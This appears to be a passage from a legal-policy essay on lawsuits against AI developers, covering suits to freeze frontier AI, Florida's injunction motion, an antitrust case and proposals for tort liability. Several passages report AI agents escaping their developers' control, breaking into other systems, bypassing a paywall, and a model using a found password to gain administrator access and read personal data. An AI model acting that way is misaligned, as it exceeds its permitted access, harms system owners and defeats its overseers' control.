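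Good lawyers help, and Hunt had none. But xAI had several large firms and still lost, before the same judge who let Mobley's case expand to millions of people. Two well-known plaintiffs' firms filed the sprawling privacy complaints against OpenAI. The lawyers' skill is also hard to separate from the strength of the case, because lawyers who get paid only if they win choose stronger cases.

The most persuasive rival explanation is that the plaintiffs in the surviving suits had specific evidence before they sued. As Ortutay notes, the states investigated Meta before suing, after newspapers had published its leaked internal research. The families suing OpenAI can quote long conversations. Mobley had a rejection sent in the middle of the night. By contrast, the two Gmail users who sued Google could say only what Gemini "could have" read, and xAI had no evidence of what OpenAI's interviewers knew.

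Early evidence may also partly explain why suits over narrow conduct succeed, since a plaintiff who knows what happened inside a company can describe exactly what it did wrong. If so, some broad suits involve real harm but fail because it is hidden. Advice to "sue over something narrower" then does little for a plaintiff who can't find out what specifically went wrong.

### Survivors can still lose

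Chambers points out that a defendant may eventually win on the law and still face expensive discovery into its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments. That gives plaintiffs bargaining power before they have proved anything. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the states' case relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, obtained through discovery. The states would not have had all of that material if Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed the whole case at the start.

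Meta's settlement with the states does not resolve the suits by individuals and school districts, and an appeals court could still accept the Section 230 defense in those cases. One such ruling might defeat thousands of claims, and might also undo K.G.M.'s verdict if it bound the California courts.

Workday also has a strong remaining argument that the federal age-discrimination statute protects job applicants only from intentional discrimination. Two federal appeals courts have agreed with that reading, HR Dive reports. AARP, which represents older Americans, has told the court that the question affects millions of job seekers, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. If a higher court sides with Workday, the nationwide age claim will end, even if the software does reject older applicants more often.

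## Suits asking courts to halt or supervise frontier AI development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop five companies from building more capable AI systems. Given how earlier suits fared, theirs looks likely to fail, because it mainly concerns a future harm that would affect everyone. But its lawyers have avoided several of the problems that ended *Hunt v. OpenAI*, and nine states, which have stronger legal powers than any advocacy group, are asking for related orders against OpenAI.

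### Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was attorney general of New Jersey until January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

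The judge in *Hunt* objected to a complaint full of "could" and "might". The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint instead starts with events that have already happened. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July and hacked another company's platform, OpenAI allegedly took days to notice. Another agent tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and one got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. These incidents are good evidence that developers can't reliably control their current agents, but much weaker evidence that a future model will kill people.

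The groups quote the companies' own leaders as evidence of that larger danger. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. A Google DeepMind paper said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity". Two days before the groups sued, Anthropic warned in a filing with the US securities regulator that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

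A plaintiff can generally use a defendant's own statements as evidence against it, so these companies will find it awkward to call the risk imaginary. But the quotations are weaker evidence than they seem. Amodei's 25% estimate covers the whole future of AI, and nobody can say how much of that risk comes from Anthropic's next model. Companies also list almost every conceivable danger in securities filings, because investors may sue over risks they omit.

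*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to forbid the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their most advanced systems as of November 12. They also want to stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable AI. The companies could apparently keep selling the chatbots they already have.

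Two months earlier, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had reported that lawyers doubted anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. Hetzscholdt thinks the groups have persuasive evidence of safety problems but will find it much harder to justify the order they want. That seems right, but the difficulty of justifying the order is also why the suit might last longer than its critics expect, since a California judge can let a claim proceed without deciding whether the plaintiffs deserve everything they ask for.

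### A state statute and diverted staff time

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) lets a court stop any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, including one a company only "proposes" to engage in. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under it, but that matters little to groups that want an injunction. The California Supreme Court held in 2017 that a private plaintiff can seek an order protecting the general public without bringing a class action.

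Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on the public's behalf without having lost anything. Some lawyers abused this by demanding settlements from large numbers of car repair shops and other small businesses over trivial violations. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models.

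They are relying on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The insurer Aetna had a policy that allegedly punished doctors for referring patients to providers outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors about it. The California Supreme Court held that this could be a loss of money or property. An organization has standing if:

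1. it has a genuine mission that existed before the dispute;
2. the practice threatens that mission;
3. it spends resources responding to the threat;
4. that spending is separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

A year later the US Supreme Court took the opposite view for federal courts. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical associations opposed to abortion said that looser rules on an abortion drug had forced them to pay for their own studies and public campaigns. The Court held that a group can't "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something it dislikes. It kept the precedent of *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982) but called the case unusual and declined to extend it. In *Havens*, a landlord's lies about vacant apartments had directly interfered with a group's housing-advice service.

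| What the group spends money on | California, under *Aetna* | Federal court, under *Alliance* |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing its own server after an AI agent breaks in | Counts | Counts |
| Helping parents whose children a chatbot has harmed | Probably counts | Doubtful |
| Researching the practice and campaigning against it | Probably counts | Does not count |
| Preparing the lawsuit | Does not count | Does not count |

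The federal rule prevents a group from gaining the right to sue over any practice just by spending money to campaign against it. The California court addressed the same problem by requiring an existing mission and costs unrelated to the lawsuit, which excludes groups formed in order to sue but few others.

The companies could still dispute the groups' claims that they gave up other work. If the Alliance for Secure AI planned to spend its whole budget on AI risks anyway, its lawyers would have trouble naming the work it gave up. Public Citizen, which works on many other subjects, could more easily show that it moved staff from a subject such as drug prices to AI agents. One plaintiff with standing is usually enough for a request for an injunction to proceed, so a weak claim from one of the four may not matter.

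### Which law are the companies breaking?

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) quotes the complaint's argument that "no other industry" may treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable. This is a good political argument, but it is legally incomplete. A drug company can't sell an untested medicine because Congress banned such sales by statute and created an agency to enforce the ban. No equivalent statute appears to require approval before a company trains a frontier model.

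A practice is "unlawful" under the UCL only if it breaks some other law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. The other two columns in this table are an assessment of how each would fare.

| Practice | Harm so far | Most promising law |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI systems to build better AI systems, which then do the same | None shown | Public nuisance |
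| Developing AGI or superintelligence | None | Public nuisance |
| Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks | No catastrophe | Public nuisance |
| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | Several break-ins | Hacking statutes |
| Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control | The July escape | Hacking statutes, if a break-in follows |

The groups have the best evidence and the clearest law on the last two practices. But the main hacking statutes require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. The July incident also happened during OpenAI's internal tests, so the company may argue that it had not deployed anything. And an order against hacking would not need to stop development, because a judge could instead forbid the companies from testing agents on machines that can reach the internet.

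The groups' claims about the first three practices rely on public nuisance. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. Those allegations follow California's statutory definition of a nuisance quite closely. Using the UCL may also help the groups avoid the rule that a private person needs a special injury to sue over a public nuisance, because California courts have often let plaintiffs use the UCL to enforce laws they couldn't have enforced directly. The companies will answer that this would make the special-injury rule pointless.

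If the "unlawful" theory fails, the groups can argue that the practices are "unfair". California courts haven't settled on one test for unfairness. Under the test most favorable to the groups, a judge weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Under a stricter test, the practice must offend a policy expressed in an existing law.

The companies can point out that California considered how to regulate frontier AI and chose milder rules. In 2024 the governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to build in the ability to shut down their models. SB 53, passed the next year, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to stop development. This is a fair point about what legislators wanted, but it doesn't settle whether the companies are protected from a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). In 1999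 the California Supreme Court held that a company is protected only if the law permits its conduct, and that a failure to forbid the conduct is not enough.

The groups also benefit from a procedural rule that a California judge can't use a demurrer to dismiss part of a claim. If all five practices belong to a single UCL claim, a sound allegation about hacking could be enough for the whole claim to survive a demurrer. The companies could respond with a motion to strike, which asks the judge to delete the unsound parts of a complaint.

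### Would a California judge decline to decide?

Even if the groups state a valid claim, the judge may refuse to hear it. California judges can abstain from a UCL case when an injunction would require them to settle a complex question of economic policy or do a regulator's job.

In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a former nursing-home resident sued a group of nursing homes for employing too few nurses. State law set a minimum number of nursing hours per patient, so the plaintiff had the kind of specific statute that the groups suing over AI lack. The appeals court still upheld an early dismissal, because a judge would have had to determine which staff counted at each home, and for how many hours, and then monitor compliance. A state health department already existed to do this work.

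Frontier AI is a more complex subject than nursing hours, and a halt would affect far more people. But the court in *Alvarado* assumed that someone better qualified was available to decide. No state agency has the power to halt a training run, so a judge who abstained here would not be deferring to any particular decision-maker. A judge might reasonably abstain from ruling on the first three practices, which require assessing the technology as a whole, and still hear the part of the case about break-ins.

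### Speech, federal law and removal

The companies may argue that a model is a form of expression and that an order against releasing one would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it, which courts almost never allow. But the groups want to limit what a system can do, regardless of the opinions it produces. Users would also keep today's chatbots, so the freeze would interfere less with the right to receive speech than an order to take ChatGPT offline would. A company that publishes its models for download, such as Meta, would have a stronger speech argument than one that runs them privately.

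Preemption looks like a weak defense for now. According to Broadband Breakfast, President Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves, and Congress has stopped short of regulating them. A president's preference does not override state law unless a statute or the Constitution supports it. Broadband Breakfast also notes that Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, want regulation. A new federal statute could preempt the groups' suit even if it were strict and gave them much of what they want.

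Removal to federal court would also be difficult. The groups have not brought a class action, and they are suing most of the defendants in their home state. The groups could make removal possible by relying on the federal hacking statute, since federal courts hear some state-law claims that depend on a federal question. But removal might gain the companies very little, because under *Alliance* the groups would probably lack standing in federal court and the case would return to state court in San Francisco.

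### Could anyone obey the order?

People bound by an injunction have to be able to tell what it forbids, which is difficult if it forbids models "more capable" than a developer's current best, because capability is hard to measure. Suppose the current best model scores 80 on a coding test and 60 on a biology test, and the next model scores 70 and 75. The average has risen from 70 to 72.5, but the new model is worse at writing code, the skill an agent needs to break into computers. A judge who looks at the average or the biology score would forbid the new model, while one who looks only at coding would allow it.

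The company could also improve the old model without training a new one, by giving it better tools or more time to work on each task. The ban on AI-directed research has a similar problem, because if an engineer asks an agent to try a thousand variations of a training method and then picks the best, it isn't obvious who directed the research.

A limit on computing power would be easier to check. The judge could forbid any training run that uses more computation than Parley Inc.'s largest run so far, much as the Supreme Court once limited a copper smelter's sulfur by the ton. But training methods improve, so the judge would have to keep lowering the limit, probably with an expert's help. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, after two years the company could train a model under the original cap that would have taken four times that much computation at the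 start.

Any freeze based on capability might also block a model that is both more capable and safer. The judge could allow exceptions, but would then in effect be licensing models by deciding which ones are safe enough.

Another problem is that a case like this could take years, while the groups believe the danger is close. They could ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies until the trial, but California law generally requires private plaintiffs who get one to post a bond to compensate the defendants if the order turns out to be wrong. If a year's delay cost each of the five companies $1 billion, the bond could reach $5 billion, which no advocacy group could pay. The law exempts public bodies from the bond requirement.

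The defendants have 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond, and courts often extend that deadline. Bot Mutiny found no response or ruling the day after the groups sued.

### Florida's motion

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in state court on June 1, 2026, accusing them of ignoring safety warnings and releasing ChatGPT knowing it was harmful (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). The state claims negligence, product liability, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance. It initially sought fairly ordinary remedies, such as financial penalties and a ban on collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

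The state went much further on September 28, when it asked for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The state also objects to the chatbot's use of first-person language and to features that prolong conversations.

As evidence, the state cites the July hack, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, and attempts to hack US government websites. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that these incidents vary in severity and that most of those investigated so far aren't known to have caused real-world harm.

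On a motion for a temporary injunction, the judge can look at evidence before discovery is over, so Florida might win an order early. But judges don't have to assume that the state's allegations are true, as they would on a motion to dismiss, and Florida must show that it will probably win the case.

The state's biggest difficulty may be showing that its claims justify a halt in development. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General asks the court to end OpenAI's harmful practices "in the State of Florida". A Florida judge with authority over OpenAI can issue orders covering its conduct in other states, but training a model there doesn't deceive anyone in Florida. If the state proves that OpenAI lied about ChatGPT's safety, the natural remedy is an order to stop lying. Only the nuisance claim comes close to supporting a limit on new models, and in the June complaint the state based that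 claim on ChatGPT's release, not on future systems.

Florida answers the charge of overreach by arguing that OpenAI has already endorsed the idea. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," Florida wrote in its motion, and Attorney General James Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request. OpenAI replied that it supports policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". OpenAI's positions are compatible, since a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down without wanting to slow down alone. But it can't easily give the same reply to the four nonprofits, which also sued its main American rivals.

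### OpenAI's pause in training

OpenAI's pause in training its strongest models came before Florida's motion. Claims Journal reports that after Florida filed, a company spokesperson described the pause, which would last until OpenAI had added more safeguards. But Fortune had reported it on September 26, two days before the motion, and connected it to another escape by the company's agents. Walker and Lotz also described it as already announced. Florida's June lawsuit may have added some pressure, but the escape is the more obvious reason for the pause.

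The pause could still affect the motion. OpenAI can argue that Florida doesn't need an emergency order against conduct the company has already stopped. Florida can answer that OpenAI decides for itself when to start again. Courts are usually suspicious of defendants who stop voluntarily, because a company could otherwise end a lawsuit by suspending the conduct for a few months. That suspicion helps a plaintiff avoid dismissal more than it helps show that a judge must act before trial.

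The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to court records that Claims Journal cites.

### What a state doesn't have to prove

Florida's consumer-protection statute lets the attorney general sue without showing a personal loss, so the state does not need to argue that it had to divert staff time. The state can seek an order against a company that is "likely to violate" the statute, and some Florida appeals courts presume irreparable harm when a government sues to enforce the law. A state can also bring a public nuisance claim without showing a special injury.

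States also avoid several procedural obstacles that private plaintiffs face. ChatGPT's users may have agreed to arbitration, but Florida hasn't, and the Supreme Court held in 2002 that an arbitration agreement between a worker and an employer did not bind a federal agency suing over the worker's treatment. The Court also held in 2014 that a suit brought by a state alone on its residents' behalf can't be removed to federal court as a mass action. OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September.

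A state's investigators can often demand documents before anyone files a lawsuit, which private plaintiffs almost never can. Florida prosecutors reviewed chat logs between ChatGPT and the Florida State University gunman and then opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, according to the Florida Attorney General's announcement of the June suit. A state can also bring in private lawyers for a difficult case. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* lists three lawyers from the private firm Keller Postman alongside the state's own.

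A state still faces the hardest questions in the nonprofits' case. It has to identify a law that the company is breaking, overcome any free-speech defense and propose an order that a judge can supervise.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want financial penalties for conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that, and people disagree about which values count, so the condition would amount to a permanent ban if a judge took "ensure" literally. Florida's condition is more practical because OpenAI could hire independent experts and a judge could check that it had done so, although somebody would still have to decide what makes a guardrail good enough.

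The states' claims about harmful conversations concern past conduct, identifiable victims and a product already on sale, while the order they seek on self-improvement concerns a future technology that played no part in those conversations. A judge could easily grant relief on the conversations and refuse the order on self-improvement.

### The suit against slowing down

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI division in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

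The subscribers' main evidence is from September 12, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed within hours. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees at several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for government support.

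The subscribers have one very good precedent, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because under the main federal antitrust statute, competitors can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Amodei seems to have anticipated the problem, since his essay asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

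The subscribers first have to show that an agreement exists. Under *Twombly*, similar behavior isn't enough, and four executives who praise the same idea in public may not have promised one another anything. The subscribers sued only six days later, when it would have been hard to identify a model delayed by the alleged deal. The companies can also argue that they were asking for regulation, since antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to the government. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

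Arbitration could also keep such claims out of court. Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT subscribers into arbitration, partly because it had to rely on OpenAI's contract with them. OpenAI could rely on its own contract here, at least against its subscribers.

The subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between powerful companies control its safety. According to the complaint, each company remains free to slow down by itself, but employees said in the July statement that competition makes this difficult. Rowley is more convincing when he argues that the companies might use a safety agreement to protect their profits, for example by delaying cheaper products.

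The subscribers and the nonprofits want opposite things, but both could win. If a judge ordered all five companies to stop building more capable models, antitrust law would have little bearing on their compliance, because they would be obeying a court. A joint settlement would be riskier for the companies, because it would be an agreement among five rivals on how fast to work, and their subscribers could sue over that agreement as well.

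## What litigation can contribute to oversight of advanced AI

The four nonprofits are asking a judge to do much of a regulator's job, which judges have usually refused to do. Narrower lawsuits already contribute to the oversight of AI companies. They compensate victims, make carelessness expensive, uncover internal documents, help define reasonable care and produce promises that a court can enforce. They do all of this much better for past injuries than for a possible future catastrophe.

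### Compensation

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement shows that a suit against an AI developer can result in payments to the owners of hundreds of thousands of works. Insurance did not cover the whole sum, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, but Anthropic could afford the rest.

Clearview AI was too small to pay a large cash settlement. It built a facial-recognition database from billions of photographs it found online, and people whose faces were in it sued, mainly under an Illinois privacy statute. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave them a claim to 23% of the company's value, a stake then worth about $52 million, instead of a fixed sum in cash. They will therefore get more money if Clearview sells more of the service they object to.

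### Deterrence

A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, but it has to weigh that reason against others. Anthropic told investors that delaying or restricting a model for extra testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

The best evidence of deterrence would be a company making its product safer because someone sued. Several changes may be examples of this, but other events at the time could also explain them.

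| Change | Suit | Announcement of the change | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI bars minors from open-ended chats | *Garcia*, October 2024 | October 29, 2025 | More suits, a federal inquiry, a new California law, a Senate bill |
| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | *Raine*, August 26, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | Press coverage, then a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| Anthropic delays training its latest model | The four nonprofits' suit, November 12, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | Break-ins by AI agents, public calls for a slowdown |

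OpenAI's parental controls are the change most likely to have resulted from a lawsuit. The company promised them on the day the Raines sued and released them 34 days later. It must have planned them before it read the complaint, but it may have known that the suit, or a newspaper article about Adam Raine's death, was coming.

Character.AI announced some new protections for minors when Megan Garcia sued, but it didn't bar minors from open-ended chats until a year later. It cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the ban. The lawsuits probably contributed to that decision, since they produced much of the news coverage, but nobody can say how much they contributed.

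The nonprofits deserve little credit for Anthropic's delay. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay will last at least six weeks and that chief executive Dario Amodei said no specific security incident prompted it. Amodei had called for slower development in September, two months before the nonprofits sued. OpenAI's pause in training also came before the Florida motion that sought to restrict it.

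Deterrence also weakens when victims don't sue. The pharmacist filter for the chatbot Parley would cost $3 million a year and prevent $7 million of harm. But if only one stroke victim in ten realizes that the chatbot played a part and wins a lawsuit, the filter would save Parley Inc. just $700,000 in damages, so the company would lose money by installing it.

### Disclosure through discovery

Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI, but the public still learned a good deal about the company from it. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the board's independent directors accusing Sam Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The board fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Anyone who relies on OpenAI's board to restrain its management would want to know about that memo, and no law had required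 the company to publish it.

Most of what companies hand over in discovery never becomes public. In the copyright cases brought by newspapers and authors, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. A researcher could use them to learn how often the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but the plaintiffs' lawyers got them under a confidentiality order, for use in those cases. OpenAI had objected to producing so many conversations, citing users' privacy, which is also a good reason not to publish them.

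The tobacco litigation had a better result for outsiders, because Minnesota made public access to the documents part of its 1998 settlement. Researchers have used the archive since. A plaintiff who only wants money has no reason to insist on public access, and a defendant may pay extra to avoid it. Companies can also settle before the most revealing testimony, as Meta did before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify.

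### Setting a standard of care

Negligence law requires reasonable care, and courts decide what that means case by case. In 1928 the crews of two tugboats missed weather warnings because they had no working radios, and the barges they were towing sank in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners provided radios then, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) the Second Circuit held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. An AI developer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals skip the same safety test.

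In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal applied ordinary negligence principles to an airline chatbot that had wrongly told a grieving customer he could claim a discount after his flight. The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It found no reason why he should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it gives companies a fairly clear idea of what a judge might expect.

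*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), written by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey for the research organization RAND, is the most detailed account of how tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence) might treat much larger accidents. They conclude that developers already face substantial legal risk if they take inadequate precautions when building, storing, testing or releasing a model, and that not using the industry's leading safety practices adds to that risk. They are much less certain about harm that other people cause by misusing a model, and expect that states may differ widely in how they treat it.

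The RAND analysis also recommends that developers and industry bodies create and publicize safety procedures. Suppose a rival publishes a cheap method for stopping agents from escaping their test environments, and Parley Inc. ignores it. If Parley's agent then damages someone's computers, the plaintiff can show the jury a specific precaution the company should have taken. But a developer may hesitate to publish a method that it can't always follow itself.

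Courts can set standards only in the cases they decide. Garcia and Character.AI settled before any jury had considered what a careful chatbot company would have done for a suicidal teenager. Even a jury verdict doesn't bind later juries, so a developer may have to wait years for an appeals court to say what the law requires.

### Binding settlement terms

A settlement can impose clear duties much sooner. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in 2020. Two years later, the company agreed to stop selling most private businesses in the United States access to its face database, and to stop serving police in Illinois for five years. If Clearview broke the agreement, the groups could go back to court without having to prove their original case.

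The agreement also shows how limited a settlement can be. Clearview kept selling to police in other states, and no other face-recognition company had to change anything.

Frontier developers have already suggested terms that a settlement could make binding. Ortutay reports that Amodei, in his November essay, proposed putting independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who read Anthropic's share registration closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the company to accept such evaluators on its own but to slow down only if the whole industry does. A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient, but it would need the other side's consent or a judge's permission to leave a settlement. A plaintiff would still need a claim strong enough to make the company settle.

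### When the harm is larger than the company

Even a strict standard of care has limited effect if the company can't pay damages for violating it. When Anthropic registered to sell shares in October 2026, it warned that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). EconoTimes adds that, according to the filing, insurers might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm.

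Insurers rely on covering many separate risks. If a million drivers each have a 1 in 20 chance of a $5,000 accident this year, their claims will total very close to $250 million. An AI catastrophe would produce all its claims at once, which could exceed insurers' capacity to pay. Insurers also lack the expertise to price the risk, because they have no record of earlier AI catastrophes to work from.

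Such a warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, although Mowshowitz thinks this filing plays down the danger. The financial point holds either way. He estimates that the company had about $131 billion before the share sale, which Ortutay says raised $81 billion. Some of that $81 billion may have gone to existing shareholders, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allowed them to sell stock too. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so victims might have to share its assets with its suppliers.

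Suppose a developer can pay at most $200 billion, and its next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster.

| Cost of the disaster | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $200 million |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $200 million |

A safeguard that would shrink the disaster from $10 trillion to $1 trillion is worth $9 billion to the public but nothing to the developer's finances. Ordinary damages therefore give the developer the least reason to guard against the worst outcomes. Its executives have other reasons to do so, since they would lose their fortunes and perhaps their lives, but those reasons have not stopped the companies from racing one another.

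### Weil's proposal for near misses

Gabriel Weil's idea of adding punitive damages after a near miss is meant to close this gap. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. His formula is

punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm ÷ probability that a compensable case arises.

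Suppose Parley Inc. releases an agent with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $50 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million. There is also a 2% chance that the same flaw will instead cause a smaller accident, in which the agent shuts down a hospital's computers and does $20 million of damage. If that happens, the court awards the hospital its $20 million plus punitive damages of

$500 million / 0.02 = $25 billion.

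Before the release, Parley Inc. has a 2% chance of paying $25 billion, so its expected liability is $500 million, equal to the expected harm of the disaster. With punitive damages, a $100 million safeguard that halves both risks would save the company about $250 million. Without them, it would save only $200,000 on the hospital's claim, plus whatever the company could expect to pay after a disaster.

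The method works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. If the chance of the hospital accident were 1 in 1,000, the award would be $500 billion, and Parley Inc. probably couldn't pay that either. The award is also very sensitive to the estimated risk of disaster. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the right award is $250 billion.

Some incidents in 2026 show how hard it would be to recognize a near miss. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one in which an Anthropic model, during a cybersecurity test, used a password it had found to gain administrator access to a real system, changed settings and read someone's personal information. The victim's loss may have been small, but a jury would have to decide whether a more capable model with the same flaw could have caused a catastrophe. Anthropic would point out that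 it found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

A developer could also respond by preventing the small accidents and ignoring the large one. If Parley Inc. protected hospitals without reducing the risk of disaster, it would avoid the lawsuit, but the public would be no safer from catastrophe. Weil concedes the problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He answers that courts should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. Punitive damages would be high only for accidents that a company can best prevent in ways that also make a catastrophe less likely. That is the right principle, but a jury would need a good understanding of AI safety to apply it.

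American law would also have to change. Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two obstacles. Victims must prove negligence, and the law greatly limits punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, but in the hospital's case they would be 1,250 times the compensation.

There is some precedent for higher punitive awards. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff far more if it had worked. But the disaster in Weil's formula would mostly hurt people other than the hospital, and in 2007 the Court held that a jury can't punish a company directly for harming people who aren't in the case. A legislature could authorize larger awards, but these limits come from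 the Constitution, so a statute might not be enough.

Weil would avoid the negligence requirement by applying strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability. He would also require developers to buy more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow, according to Harvard College's (2026) description of a February 2026 talk. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect the models, because their own money would be at stake up to the limit of what they are willing to cover.

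### Are courts good at this?

Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the RAND analysis, regards tort law as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives, as do Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He thinks liability directly addresses the basic problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people, by making developers pay for those risks.

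Part of the disagreement is about whether litigation is fast enough. Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and almost four years later no jury has decided whether its software discriminates. AI systems change substantially in that time. Supporters of liability can answer that a company that expects to pay damages in five years has a reason to be careful today. This argument is persuasive for a large company with a long future, but less so for a start-up that may not exist by then, or for a disaster after which no one could pay.

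Another part is about courts' lack of expertise, which also worried the Supreme Court in the power companies' climate case. But a court in a negligence case has an easier question to answer than a regulator does, because it already knows what went wrong and has to decide only whether a careful company would have prevented it.

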